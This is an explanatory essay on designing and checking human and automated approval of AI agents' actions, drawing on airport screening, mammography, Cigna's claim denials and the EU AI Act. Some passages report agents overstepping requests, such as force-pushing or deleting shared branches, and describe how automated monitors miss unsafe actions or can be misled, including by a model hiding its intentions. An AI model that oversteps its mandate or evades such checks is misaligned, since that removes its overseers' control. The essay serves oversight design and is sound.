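Plans are still a good place to ask for a person's judgement. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to buy a laptop charger. The agent plans to look on Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft sells the official one. By changing one line of the plan, the user prevents a series of wrong steps and doesn't have to spot the mistake later, when the agent asks for approval to click "buy".

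Approving a plan leaves the details open. The steps in Magentic-UI are ordinary sentences, so a user who accepts "find a charger" hasn't accepted a particular charger or price. Plan approval is therefore much weaker than a bound approval, so Magentic-UI still requires the user's approval before irreversible actions and for a new plan if the old one fails. The assistant in *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) lets users edit the plan and then approve or change every action, which gives them more control but brings back the prompts that a plan could have avoided.

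Most refunds have only one step, so batches would suit Alice better than plans. The shop could show her 20 small refunds in a table, with each refund's amount beside the price paid and the most unusual refunds first. A refund of ten times the price would stand out more there than on its own screen. She should be able to remove any row, and her approval should cover exactly the rows that remain.

With a batch, however, one careless click would release 20 refunds instead of one. A table also has little room for evidence, so an error that shows up only in a customer's message would be easier to miss. Batches are therefore best for small, similar actions that Alice can judge from a few numbers. For refunds that the agent hasn't proposed yet, she would have to approve limits instead, as the chemistry laboratory's researcher did.

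### Letting software approve

The software can also decide the remaining cases itself. Claude Code's auto mode does this with a language model in two stages. In the first, the model gives a quick yes or no and blocks when in doubt. If the answer is no, the model considers the same action again, reasoning step by step.

When Anthropic described the system in March 2026, it reported these results:

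| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed, out of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through more of the actions that should be stopped. The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%.

A person could replace the second stage. If the first stage worked as well on refunds as it does on coding actions, which is a big assumption, it would send Alice about 17 good refunds a day and 1.87 of the two bad ones. If she caught 17% of the bad refunds she saw, she would stop about 0.3 a day. The model's second stage would stop 1.66 and wrongly block fewer than one good refund. To match it, Alice would have to catch 89% of the bad refunds that reached her. A careful reviewer with only 19 decisions a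 day might manage that, but the shop shouldn't assume so.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the outcomes of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the agent can reach. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. In four of those cases the agent found a safer way to continue, so it had to stop and ask the user only three times.

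The automated reviewer also refused 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overreached. But testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a security guarantee. They add that it isn't designed to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do damage inside the sandbox.

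Anthropic has since changed its own check. By August 2026, auto mode had an outright ban on sending code or secrets to outside destinations. It also checked whether a repository was public before sharing anything there, and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks before and after some of these changes, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks differed from the 52 real actions, so the result doesn't mean that the 17% has fallen to 7%.

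In another commissioned evaluation, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent with hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. Auto mode accounts for little of this result, since only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without any permission checks.

The independent results are much worse. Ji and colleagues found that, even among the actions the check examined, it missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. They designed the tasks to be ambiguous and ran them before the later changes, so they don't regard their figures as contradicting Anthropic's. But people do give agents vague instructions, and a check that works well on ordinary traffic can be unreliable when they do.

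Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode might be a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. Its advice to keep human review for high-stakes infrastructure is compatible with the poor results of its 1,053 testers, because the advice depends on careful review and most of the testers evidently weren't careful. An organisation that follows this advice needs to send reviewers few enough decisions that they can examine each one properly.

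### What only the user knows

Wang and colleagues argue that software can't take over approval completely, because only people know what they intend. A request such as "fix this bug" doesn't specify what else the agent may change along the way. The answer may depend on the user's circumstances or tolerance for risk, which even a more capable model can't recover if they appear nowhere in the conversation. They also point out that an attacker who can manipulate the agent's model might manipulate the model that checks it.

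Auto mode's mistakes support the argument about intent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the model treated this as permission to force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history. A person reading the exact command could have said immediately whether they wanted that.

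The argument about manipulation is weaker. Auto mode's check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read, so hidden instructions on a web page can't reach the check directly. This reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, and misleading text can fool people too.

People's knowledge of their own intentions helps only if they read the approval prompt, and Wang and colleagues accept that current approval systems encourage people to click without reading. They recommend approving low-risk actions automatically and asking a person about the rest. They cite a research system that stopped every targeted attack this way while completing only 2% less useful work. They therefore disagree with the developers of automated approvers mainly about who should decide the risky cases.

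Whether a recommendation should reach a person may depend on whose intentions matter. A programmer who set an agent a task knows things about the task that no record contains. Alice didn't ask for the refunds, and software can also read most of what she needs to know, because it is in the shop's refund policy and order history. The case for human review is therefore weaker for routine refunds than for a personal coding agent.

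It would also help to ask people about the missing fact instead of the whole action. In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code, and the agent tried to delete copies on a shared server. The software couldn't tell whether to delete the shared copies too, but the user could have answered that question in a second. Similarly, the software could ask Alice whether to bend the refund policy for a loyal customer whose kettle broke a day after the deadline.

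## Keeping reviewers attentive and checking that they are

With fewer refunds to review, Alice has more time for each one, but she can still approve them unread. The shop could make her record her own decision before she sees the agent's, plant errors in her queue, limit her hours or have a colleague check the same refunds. It would also need to check whether these measures worked.

### Does approving wear down the approver?

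Mitchell and colleagues argue in their August 2026 position paper that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who leave the work to a machine lose skills, including those they need to check it, as Bainbridge warned. Developers could make the problem worse by counting people's approvals as successes when they train agents. A tired reviewer may approve whatever reads smoothly, so training would favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, and later reviewers would find errors harder to see.

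Much of the paper's evidence comes from people who use AI to write, study or program. One study it cites found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Such findings make a loss of skill plausible, but they don't show whether months of approving lower a reviewer's catch rate. The training loop is also a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues address the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that people only have to evaluate search results, whereas they have to authorise an agent's actions. This explains why approving is harder but doesn't show that people can't get better at it.

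The paper proposes about two dozen remedies and tests none of them. Researchers have tried a few on people judging AI output, including forced pauses, clearer screens and limits that reduce the number of prompts. The best evidence on breaks and double reading comes from people who search X-ray images for weapons or cancer, and planted errors are already routine at airports. The paper reports no trials of rotation, refresher training or regular work without AI in approval work. Still, Mitchell and colleagues give a good reason to try breaks, rotation, planted errors and audits. These measures don't depend on the reviewer's judgement at the time, so they can work even when it is poor.

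### Judging before seeing the recommendation

If Alice sees the agent's proposed $480 refund first, she may look for reasons it could be right. The shop could instead show her the complaint and the order, ask what she would refund, and reveal the agent's figure only after she has entered $48. The mismatch would then expose the error. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before they can proceed.

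Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, helped by a simulated AI system that identified this ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people answered first and could then revise their answer. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The researchers compared these designs with ones that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and with no AI at all:

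| | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | n/a |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, although people who had never seen its suggestion still did much better. Across all questions, the designs made no real difference to accuracy. These averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time with the designs and 72% without them. That gap could be due to chance, but it would matter in a queue where 99% of recommendations are right. If the same changes applied to the shop's refunds, reviewers would catch 0.4 more errors a day but decide about ten more good refunds wrongly.

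The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer judging first to a simple delay. Participants found these designs more complex to use. A 30-second wait on each of Alice's 200 daily refunds would total an hour and 40 minutes.

A newer test is less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI system's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. After giving a first opinion, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth had no extra questions. People asked about assumptions accepted fewer flawed drafts than people asked "what if", but none of the first three groups differed reliably from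 the group with no extra questions. An analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks ranked the assumptions group last for accuracy.

Participants rated doing both exercises as the most helpful, though it had no clear benefit. The shop therefore shouldn't choose a forced pause based on which one reviewers prefer.

Judging first can also make people stubborn. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists were reluctant to accept AI suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the AI was right. Clear automation bias was fairly uncommon, at about 7%. If Alice misread an order and typed 38 dollars, she might defend her figure against a correct recommendation of 48. The shop could limit this risk and the extra work by asking her to judge first only on large refunds.

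### Planting known errors

A *seeded test item* is a known bad recommendation that the organisation places in the queue with execution disabled. If Alice approves a fake refund of 480 dollars, no money moves and the shop records a miss.

Airports have done this for years and call it threat image projection. The X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, then tells the security officer whether they found it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, give three reasons for the practice: it shows officers threats more often, gives them feedback they would otherwise hardly ever get, and measures how many threats each officer finds. At many airports, EU rules require officers who score below a minimum to take extra training and pass a test before they return to screening.

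The case for seeding rests mostly on the low-prevalence effect. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies in which people looked at fewer objects in each image when targets were rare. Seeding adds targets, which should counteract this, but it may also produce more false alarms.

Realistic fakes are hard to make. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 officers rate 600 of the doctored images from their own airport. The officers judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 65% of images where the software had added the threat to loose items in a tray, but in only 8% where it had added the threat to a bag. An officer who learns to spot such images can score well without getting better at finding weapons.

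Officers at that airport found 88% of the planted threats. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) mentions an undercover test in which airport staff missed over 70% of mock weapons and explosives. The settings differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gap is a reason not to assume that a good score on planted errors carries over to real ones. The shop should base its fakes on mistakes the agent has made, changing the customer and the amount. If every fake were a refund of ten times the price, Alice would learn to check for that and perhaps nothing else.

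### Breaks, session limits and rotation

European rules let airport officers inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, followed by a ten-minute break or a switch to another task. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) report that this limit probably comes from older vigilance experiments and isn't based on research on baggage. They tested it at an airport for four months, letting 22 officers screen for up to 60 minutes while 19 others kept to the usual 20.

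The first group found a stable share of planted threats throughout a session when the workload was low or average. When it was high, officers sped up as the session went on and missed more. An earlier airport study found a similar pattern. At more than 5.4 images a minute, detection fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. Buser and colleagues suggest considering a limit of 30 or 40 minutes. However, their officers could stop whenever they felt tired, and sessions in the longer group averaged only 35 minutes. The results are therefore better evidence for letting people choose when to stop than for making them work for an hour.

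Taylor-Phillips and colleagues studied a task with numbers similar to Alice's. They followed 360 experts who read mammograms from 1,069,566 women, of whom 0.82% had a cancer that screening detected. The experts chose their own pace and breaks. Over 200 consecutive cases, their average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55, but they didn't get worse at detecting cancer. The share of women they called back for further tests, most of whom would have been healthy, also fell from 4.66% to 3.24%.

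A break of 20 minutes or more partly reversed this improvement. Afterward, the experts worked more slowly and called more women back, but found no more cancers. Breaks might also make Alice reject more good refunds without catching more bad ones. But a Norwegian study of mammograms found a decline of about 5% in cancers detected over the first 100 cases, so the English result may not hold everywhere. Neither group of experts was approving a machine's suggestions, which may be easier to do without paying attention.

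Breaks also use up reviewing time. If Alice had to stop for ten minutes after every 20 minutes of reviewing, she would have five hours and 20 minutes left for 200 refunds, or 96 seconds each instead of 144. Unless the shop shortened her queue, the breaks meant to relieve fatigue would add time pressure. Letting her pause when she likes and keeping the pace reasonable seems better supported than a fixed timetable.

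Rotation gives the reviewer a different task instead of a rest. Yu and colleagues suggest it for code review, so that no one person handles too many agent-written changes, but they haven't tested it. A new reviewer won't have the old one's habits, but won't know how this particular agent goes wrong either. The shop could reduce this loss of knowledge by having Alice and a colleague alternate between refunds and customer calls, so that both stay familiar with the queue.

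### A second reviewer

If Alice and her colleague Ben each catch half of the bad refunds, and their misses are unrelated, together they catch

1 − (1 − 0.5)² = 75%

An incorrect refund would get through only if Alice and Ben both missed it. But some errors are hard for anyone to catch. If the screen leaves out the price paid, Ben will probably miss the 480-dollar refund for the same reason as Alice.

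Two reviewers may also rely on each other. Alice knows that Ben will look at the refund after her, and Ben knows that she has already looked at it. Each therefore has less reason to open the customer's message, and if the refund is wrong, neither is clearly to blame. Suppose this lowers each person's catch rate from 50% to 30%. Together they would catch 51%, about what Alice caught alone, and use twice the staff time. If each caught less than about 29%, the pair would do worse than one careful reviewer.

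In the English breast screening programme, two experts read each woman's mammograms independently. Screening detected 8,761 cancers, and symptoms revealed another 2,046 within three years. Screening therefore found 81% of the total, though some of the later cancers may not have been visible at the time. Because every case had two readers, we can't tell from these figures how much the second one added, or whether either relied on the other.

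The trial that supplied the data also tested having the two experts read a batch in opposite orders, so that if their attention faded, the cases one expert read while tired would reach the other while fresh. Reversing the order had no effect in short sessions, as one would expect if the experts' ability to detect cancer wasn't fading.

To keep the reviews independent, the shop should hide each reviewer's decision until both have answered. It could also give them different jobs, with Alice checking the amount against the order and Ben checking the claim against the photo. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) recommends allocating tasks explicitly when several people share oversight. Dividing the work makes it clear who missed what, but then only one person checks for each kind of error.

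A second reviewer also adds false rejections. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 1% of good refunds and either can stop a payment, the number of customers wrongly refused each day rises from about two to nearly four. Sending disagreements to a manager would reduce that number but take up the manager's time. For most shops, a second reviewer probably makes sense only for the largest refunds.

### Practice without AI

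After a year of approving AI recommendations, Alice may no longer remember how to work out a refund when a customer returns part of a discounted bundle. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the task without AI, so somebody still understands it well enough to notice mistakes.

The nearest experimental support comes from a 1996 flight simulation experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, which Mitchell and colleagues cite when discussing rotation. Participants took back an automated monitoring task for ten minutes, and detected more of the automation's failures after it resumed. This shows that a short period of manual work can restore attention within a session, a separate benefit from preserving skills over years.

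The shop could combine practice with judging first. Each day, its software could pick ten refunds at random, hide the agent's answer and have Alice work them out from the order and the policy. If each took five minutes instead of 144 seconds, this would add 26 minutes to her day. She would see a bad refund this way only about once every ten days, so the exercise would catch few errors directly. But it would show the shop where her answers differ from the agent's, and in some of those cases Alice may be the one who has misunderstood the policy.

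### Four outcomes to count

To find out whether a remedy works, the shop has to record more than approvals and rejections. Lonkar distinguishes four outcomes of a review:

| Outcome | Example | How the shop finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Error corrected | Alice changes 480 dollars to 48 | From the log, once someone confirms that 48 was right |
| Error accepted | Alice approves 480 dollars | From an audit, since the customer has little reason to complain |
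| Correct output changed | Alice refuses a valid refund of 48 dollars | From the customer's complaint, or an audit |
| Case escalated | Alice can't tell whether the kettle arrived broken and asks a manager | From the log, with the right answer to follow |

The list leaves out the most common outcome, a good refund that Alice approves, because it needs no action. The shop still has to count it to calculate the false rejection rate. Bad corrections belong with the accepted errors. If Alice notices that 480 is wrong but changes it to 84, the log will record an edit, but the customer will still receive too much.

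Complaints give a biased picture of these outcomes because customers who are wrongly refused money complain, while those who receive too much mostly don't report it. A manager who relied on complaints would conclude that Alice rejects too many refunds and encourage her to approve more.

Counting the two kinds of mistake separately can also reveal changes that overall accuracy hides. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared a design that recommends an answer with one that helps people weigh hypotheses. The 290 participants performed equally well with both, but the recommendations led them to require less evidence and changed which mistakes they made. Experts were as susceptible to these effects as novices.

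Escalations need a separate count from catches and misses. Counting them as catches would let Alice get a perfect score by sending everything to her manager, while counting them as misses would give her a reason to guess instead of escalating. For every review, Lonkar would record the action, the time, a reason code and any later correction, which is enough to reclassify cases once the right answer is known.

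### Reading the reviewer's log

Most of the measures a shop can get cheaply are useful for deciding where to look, and each is easy to manipulate:

| Measure | What it can show | How a reviewer could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | That the agent, the queue or the reviewer has changed, but not which | Reject a few harmless refunds |
| Decision time | Approvals too fast for anyone to have read the request | Leave each request open for a while before clicking |
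| Streak of approvals | Which stretches of work to recheck first | Interrupt each streak with a needless rejection |
| Seeded catch rate | The share of planted errors that the reviewer stops | Learn what the fakes look like, or reject anything unusual |

Reviewers can get faster without becoming careless. The mammogram experts sped up without missing more cancers, and the airport officers with planted threats sped up without missing more threats, as long as their workload was moderate. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviewers spend longer on complicated actions, which is more informative than whether they are getting faster. If Alice takes eight seconds on both a 10-dollar refund and a disputed 900-dollar one, she probably isn't reading either closely. Mitchell and colleagues also propose tracking whether reviewers open more evidence when the stakes rise, though Alice could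 get around that measure by opening every link without reading any of them.

Yu and colleagues recommend auditing long streaks of approvals. But long streaks are normal at the shop. If each refund has a 1% chance of being bad, a reviewer who never makes a mistake will approve all 200 of a day's refunds about one day in seven. A streak is therefore a reason to recheck some of those refunds, not to reprimand Alice.

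Of these measures, only the seeded catch rate directly shows whether she notices errors. The shop should always read it alongside her false rejection rate, since she could catch every planted error by rejecting everything. Managers who want to reassure a regulator or customers could also inflate the catch rate by planting only obvious errors.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that all such tracking is workplace surveillance, and that an employer can reuse the data to judge staff. They also cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, if Alice's bonus depends on her catch rate, she has a strong reason to study the fakes.

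### How many seeded items it takes

Suppose Alice catches five of her first ten seeded items. Her catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%, so the shop has learned very little. The number of items needed for a 95% confidence interval of a given width is approximately

*n* = 1.96² × *c*(1 − *c*) / *E*²

where *c* is the catch rate and *E* is the margin of error on either side. The shop doesn't know *c* in advance, so it should use 50%, which gives the largest *n*. For a margin of ten percentage points,

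*n* = 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 ≈ 96

At two seeded items a day, this takes 48 working days, or nearly ten weeks. Narrowing the margin to five points would take four times as long. The real queue also contains about 96 bad refunds over 48 days, but someone would have to recheck all 9,600 refunds to find them.

Comparisons need more items. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 30% between the morning and the afternoon, the shop would need about 90 items in each half of the day, which would take 90 working days. If it split 96 items evenly among four kinds of error, it would have only 24 of each kind and a margin of about 20 points.

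Lonkar points out that observing no errors doesn't prove there is no risk. For example, if Alice caught all of her first 20 seeded items, her true miss rate could still be as high as 14%.

Airports can measure each officer's detection rate much more precisely because they plant many more tests. Officers in the longer-session group of Buser and colleagues' study saw an average of 287 planted threats each, among about 13,000 images. For an officer who finds 88% of them, the margin of error is about four percentage points. The shop could pool results from several reviewers to measure the effect of a new screen or break schedule sooner, but it couldn't use the average to determine whether Alice in particular needed help.

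### Whether seeding changes what it measures

The shop could get its answer sooner by planting more errors, but each one makes bad refunds more common in Alice's queue:

| Seeded items a day | Share of the queue that is bad | Working days to reach 96 items |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | n/a |
| 2 | 2.0% | 48 |
| 5 | 3.4% | 20 |
| 10 | 5.7% | 10 |
| 20 | 10.0% | 5 |

Even two a day doubles the apparent base rate of bad refunds, from 1% to 2%. To justify a rejection, evidence then needs to be only about 50 times as likely for a bad refund as for a good one, instead of 99 times, so Alice would be right to reject more. Most laboratory experiments compare a base rate of 1% or 2% with one of 50%, so they don't show how much this smaller change would affect her.

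If seeding makes Alice more alert, that is welcome, but her measured catch rate then applies only while the seeding continues. A shop that planted 20 errors a day for a week, measured her catch rate and then stopped would overestimate how many real errors she catches for the rest of the year. It would do better to seed at a low, steady rate indefinitely. Measurement then takes longer, but Alice keeps working under the conditions in which she was measured.

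The shop should tell reviewers that the queue contains test items, roughly how often they appear and how it will use the results. Staff would probably discover secret tests the first time a reviewer asked about a refund that didn't exist, and they might then treat every odd request as a trick. Knowing about the tests may make Alice more careful, which is part of their purpose.

She shouldn't know the exact number of fakes each day, because if she knew there were always two, she could relax after finding both. The software should vary the number around an average of two and place the fakes at random times, which would also let the shop compare early and late catch rates fairly. It should reveal each fake soon after her decision, so that she doesn't worry about having sent 480 dollars to a stranger, and then retire it so that she can't learn to recognise it. For the first few months, the shop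 would be wise to use the results only to improve the screen, the workload and the training, because 20 or 30 fakes per person are too few to reliably tell a careless reviewer from an unlucky one.

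## Time, authority and responsibility in the approving role

Breaks and planted errors can keep Alice attentive, but she also needs time to read each refund, access to the facts and permission to reject it. Her employer decides whether she has these. Without them, a careful reviewer may approve the same refunds as a careless one.

### Bulk denials at Cigna

In many US states, a health insurer must have one of its doctors review a claim before refusing it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how doctors at the insurer Cigna did this. Software called PxDx compared the code for a test or treatment with the patient's diagnosis. If the pair wasn't on Cigna's list of accepted pairs, the software passed the claim to a medical director for denial. Internal documents showed that directors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an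 average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said directors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

At that pace, the 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for 78 doctors. Former executives said that an ordinary medical denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims without question. When it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, it expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per claim. A proper review of each claim would have cost more than that, so the savings depended on doctors barely reviewing the claims.

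Cigna also sent its directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. One director had denied 121,000 claims in two months. A colleague who took the time to open files would have looked slow by comparison.

In its public reply, Cigna says it uses PxDx for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims the software checks. It also says that the check comes after treatment, so nobody goes without care, and that directors have no incentive to deny claims. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing, the company adds that directors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. It calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but doesn't offer another.

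The 94% are claims that no director needs to see, so they don't show how well directors review denials. Judging that would require knowing how often directors refused to sign a denial the software had proposed, and neither ProPublica's figures nor Cigna's include this. Appeals would reveal few mistakes, since Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. One patient who appealed over a $350 vitamin D test won only after an independent doctor reviewed the case, seven months after the test. ProPublica later reported that Cigna customers with Medicare Advantage plans (private plans for mostly older Americans) appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment in advance, and that about 80% of the appealed refusals were overturned. That was a different process, and people presumably appeal when they have a strong case, so the 80% can't be used as an error rate for PxDx.

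Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits but let them challenge how Cigna made its decisions. Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that directors did decide, using the software. The judge held that the promise couldn't mean that an algorithm decides "so long as a medical director pushes the button". California law also reserves such denials for qualified health professionals, and the judge doubted that a doctor could oversee the software in 1.2 seconds.

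At this stage the judge had to assume that the patients' account was true, so the ruling doesn't establish what the directors did. The judge also removed three of the six original plaintiffs from this part of the case, because Cigna's evidence showed that PxDx hadn't handled their claims. Cigna still contests the rest of the case, and in its formal answer denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" (Cigna, 2025). By August 2026, the company had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and the court had set the trial for November 2027. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the plaintiffs asked on 30 October to represent a class of 3 million people.

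### Polish clerks and the computed profile

ProPublica reported that Cigna's medical directors never saw the patient's file. Clerks in Poland's job centres rarely disagreed with the computer's result, even though they met the unemployed person face to face.

From 2014, software sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. According to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), it used 24 pieces of information, such as age, disability and answers to an interview, and scored each one from 0 to 8. The Berlin research institute HIIG reported that 2% of people fell into the first profile, 65% into the second and 33% into the third. The third was for people with serious difficulties, such as addiction or chronic illness, and in practice job centres offered them little. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social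 citizenship through information technology*, write that the unemployed had no right of appeal, so the clerk was the main protection against a wrong profile.

The clerk could accept or refuse the computed profile. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that, in early statistics, clerks overrode it in just under 1 in 100 cases. Most clerks lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned an override. The labour ministry had told them that the profile was advice and that staff had the final say, but also that it wanted job centres to make more uniform decisions.

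An override rate below 1% would be fine if the software were right 99% of the time. No one measured its accuracy, but the state audit office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and in the government's own evaluation 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work. The rate may also understate the clerks' influence. The interview questions sounded open, but the clerk had to match each reply to a preset answer, and the question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 to choose from. Some clerks adjusted the result to suit the person, and if they did so by choosing a different answer, the software would have recorded no override.

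Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the system in 2018 on the formal ground that parliament, not the government, should have specified which data the software could use. The ruling therefore didn't settle how much review a clerk owed each person. The government decided to abolish the system by December 2019.

### Screeners who overrode wrong scores

Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better. They decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20 for the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home or reported again. If the score for removal risk was 18 or higher, the screen labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

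Then a software fault caused some scores to be calculated from wrong inputs, often with a family's history recorded as zero. This created a natural experiment that would have been unethical to set up deliberately. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff saw and the decisions they made, using 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

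Staff investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those mislabelled as mandatory. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. Social workers then visited the families, and opened a case or provided services in more than half of the investigations with understated scores, compared with 15% of the rest. The screeners' suspicions therefore seem to have been justified.

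Staff overrode 43% of the mistaken mandatory labels, but this is weak evidence that they could recognize the mistakes, because they also overrode about 34% of all mandatory labels. The formula used earlier for Anthropic's testers gives a sensitivity of only about 0.24 for these labels, where zero is no better than guessing, and about 0.78 for the understated scores. Both numbers are rough because the corrected score is itself a prediction, and a screener could have good reasons to depart from it, such as a recent investigation of the family.

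### Why the screeners disagreed more often

The three groups worked under very different conditions:

| | Cigna's directors | Polish clerks | Allegheny screeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence available | Codes and coverage policy, but no patient file, according to former staff | An interview with the person | The call and the county's own records |
| Time | 1.2 seconds on average, which Cigna disputes | Too little to consider most cases in detail | Enough to inspect the records |
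| Obstacle to disagreeing | A scorecard that tracked speed | Fear of supervisors | A supervisor's approval, for the highest scores |
| How often they disagreed | Unknown | Under 1% | About 34% of mandatory labels |

De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the screeners' success mainly to the records. When the software wrongly counted a family's earlier contacts with the county as zero, staff could still look up the real number. They also had time to do so, and they had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. Staff who had only worked with a score might do worse. Because the study was retrospective and varied none of these conditions, it can't show how much each one mattered.

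Access to evidence alone can't explain the contrast, because the Polish clerks could question the person directly. The formal power to override can't explain it either, because the clerks had it in every case, while the screeners had to ask a supervisor when they disagreed with a mandatory label. Asking may even have made disagreement safer, since a supervisor who approves an override shares responsibility for it. That is only a guess, but it would explain why having to ask didn't stop the screeners.

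The jobs also differed. The county could investigate only about 45% of reports before and after it introduced the tool, so screeners were used to turning cases down and treated the score as one consideration among several. In Poland, the clerk's decision was whether to accept the profile. *How context matters* (2025), a study of the Polish system, argues that research on oversight has focused too much on the limits of people's thinking. It found that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology also shaped what clerks did.

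The comparison suggests some easy changes for the shop. Alice should be able to open the order history without leaving the queue, and managers shouldn't rank her by refunds cleared per hour. If she can't decide a case in the usual time, she needs to be able to set it aside without falling behind a target.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which deals with oversight, applies only to AI systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used to assess job applicants, creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. It would almost certainly not cover Alice's refund queue. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) quotes the article's aim as to "prevent or minimize the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights".

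Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed. It must design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
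- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 adds that the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article doesn't mention time, although it would be hard to argue that someone with 1.2 seconds per case has the necessary support. The Act also doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. An organisation could train its reviewers about automation bias and give them an override button, and they could still miss most errors, so a regulator would also want results from tests with planted errors.

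The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum authorities where they consider it disproportionate. Separate verification matters because a second reviewer who relies on the first adds little.

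These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law.

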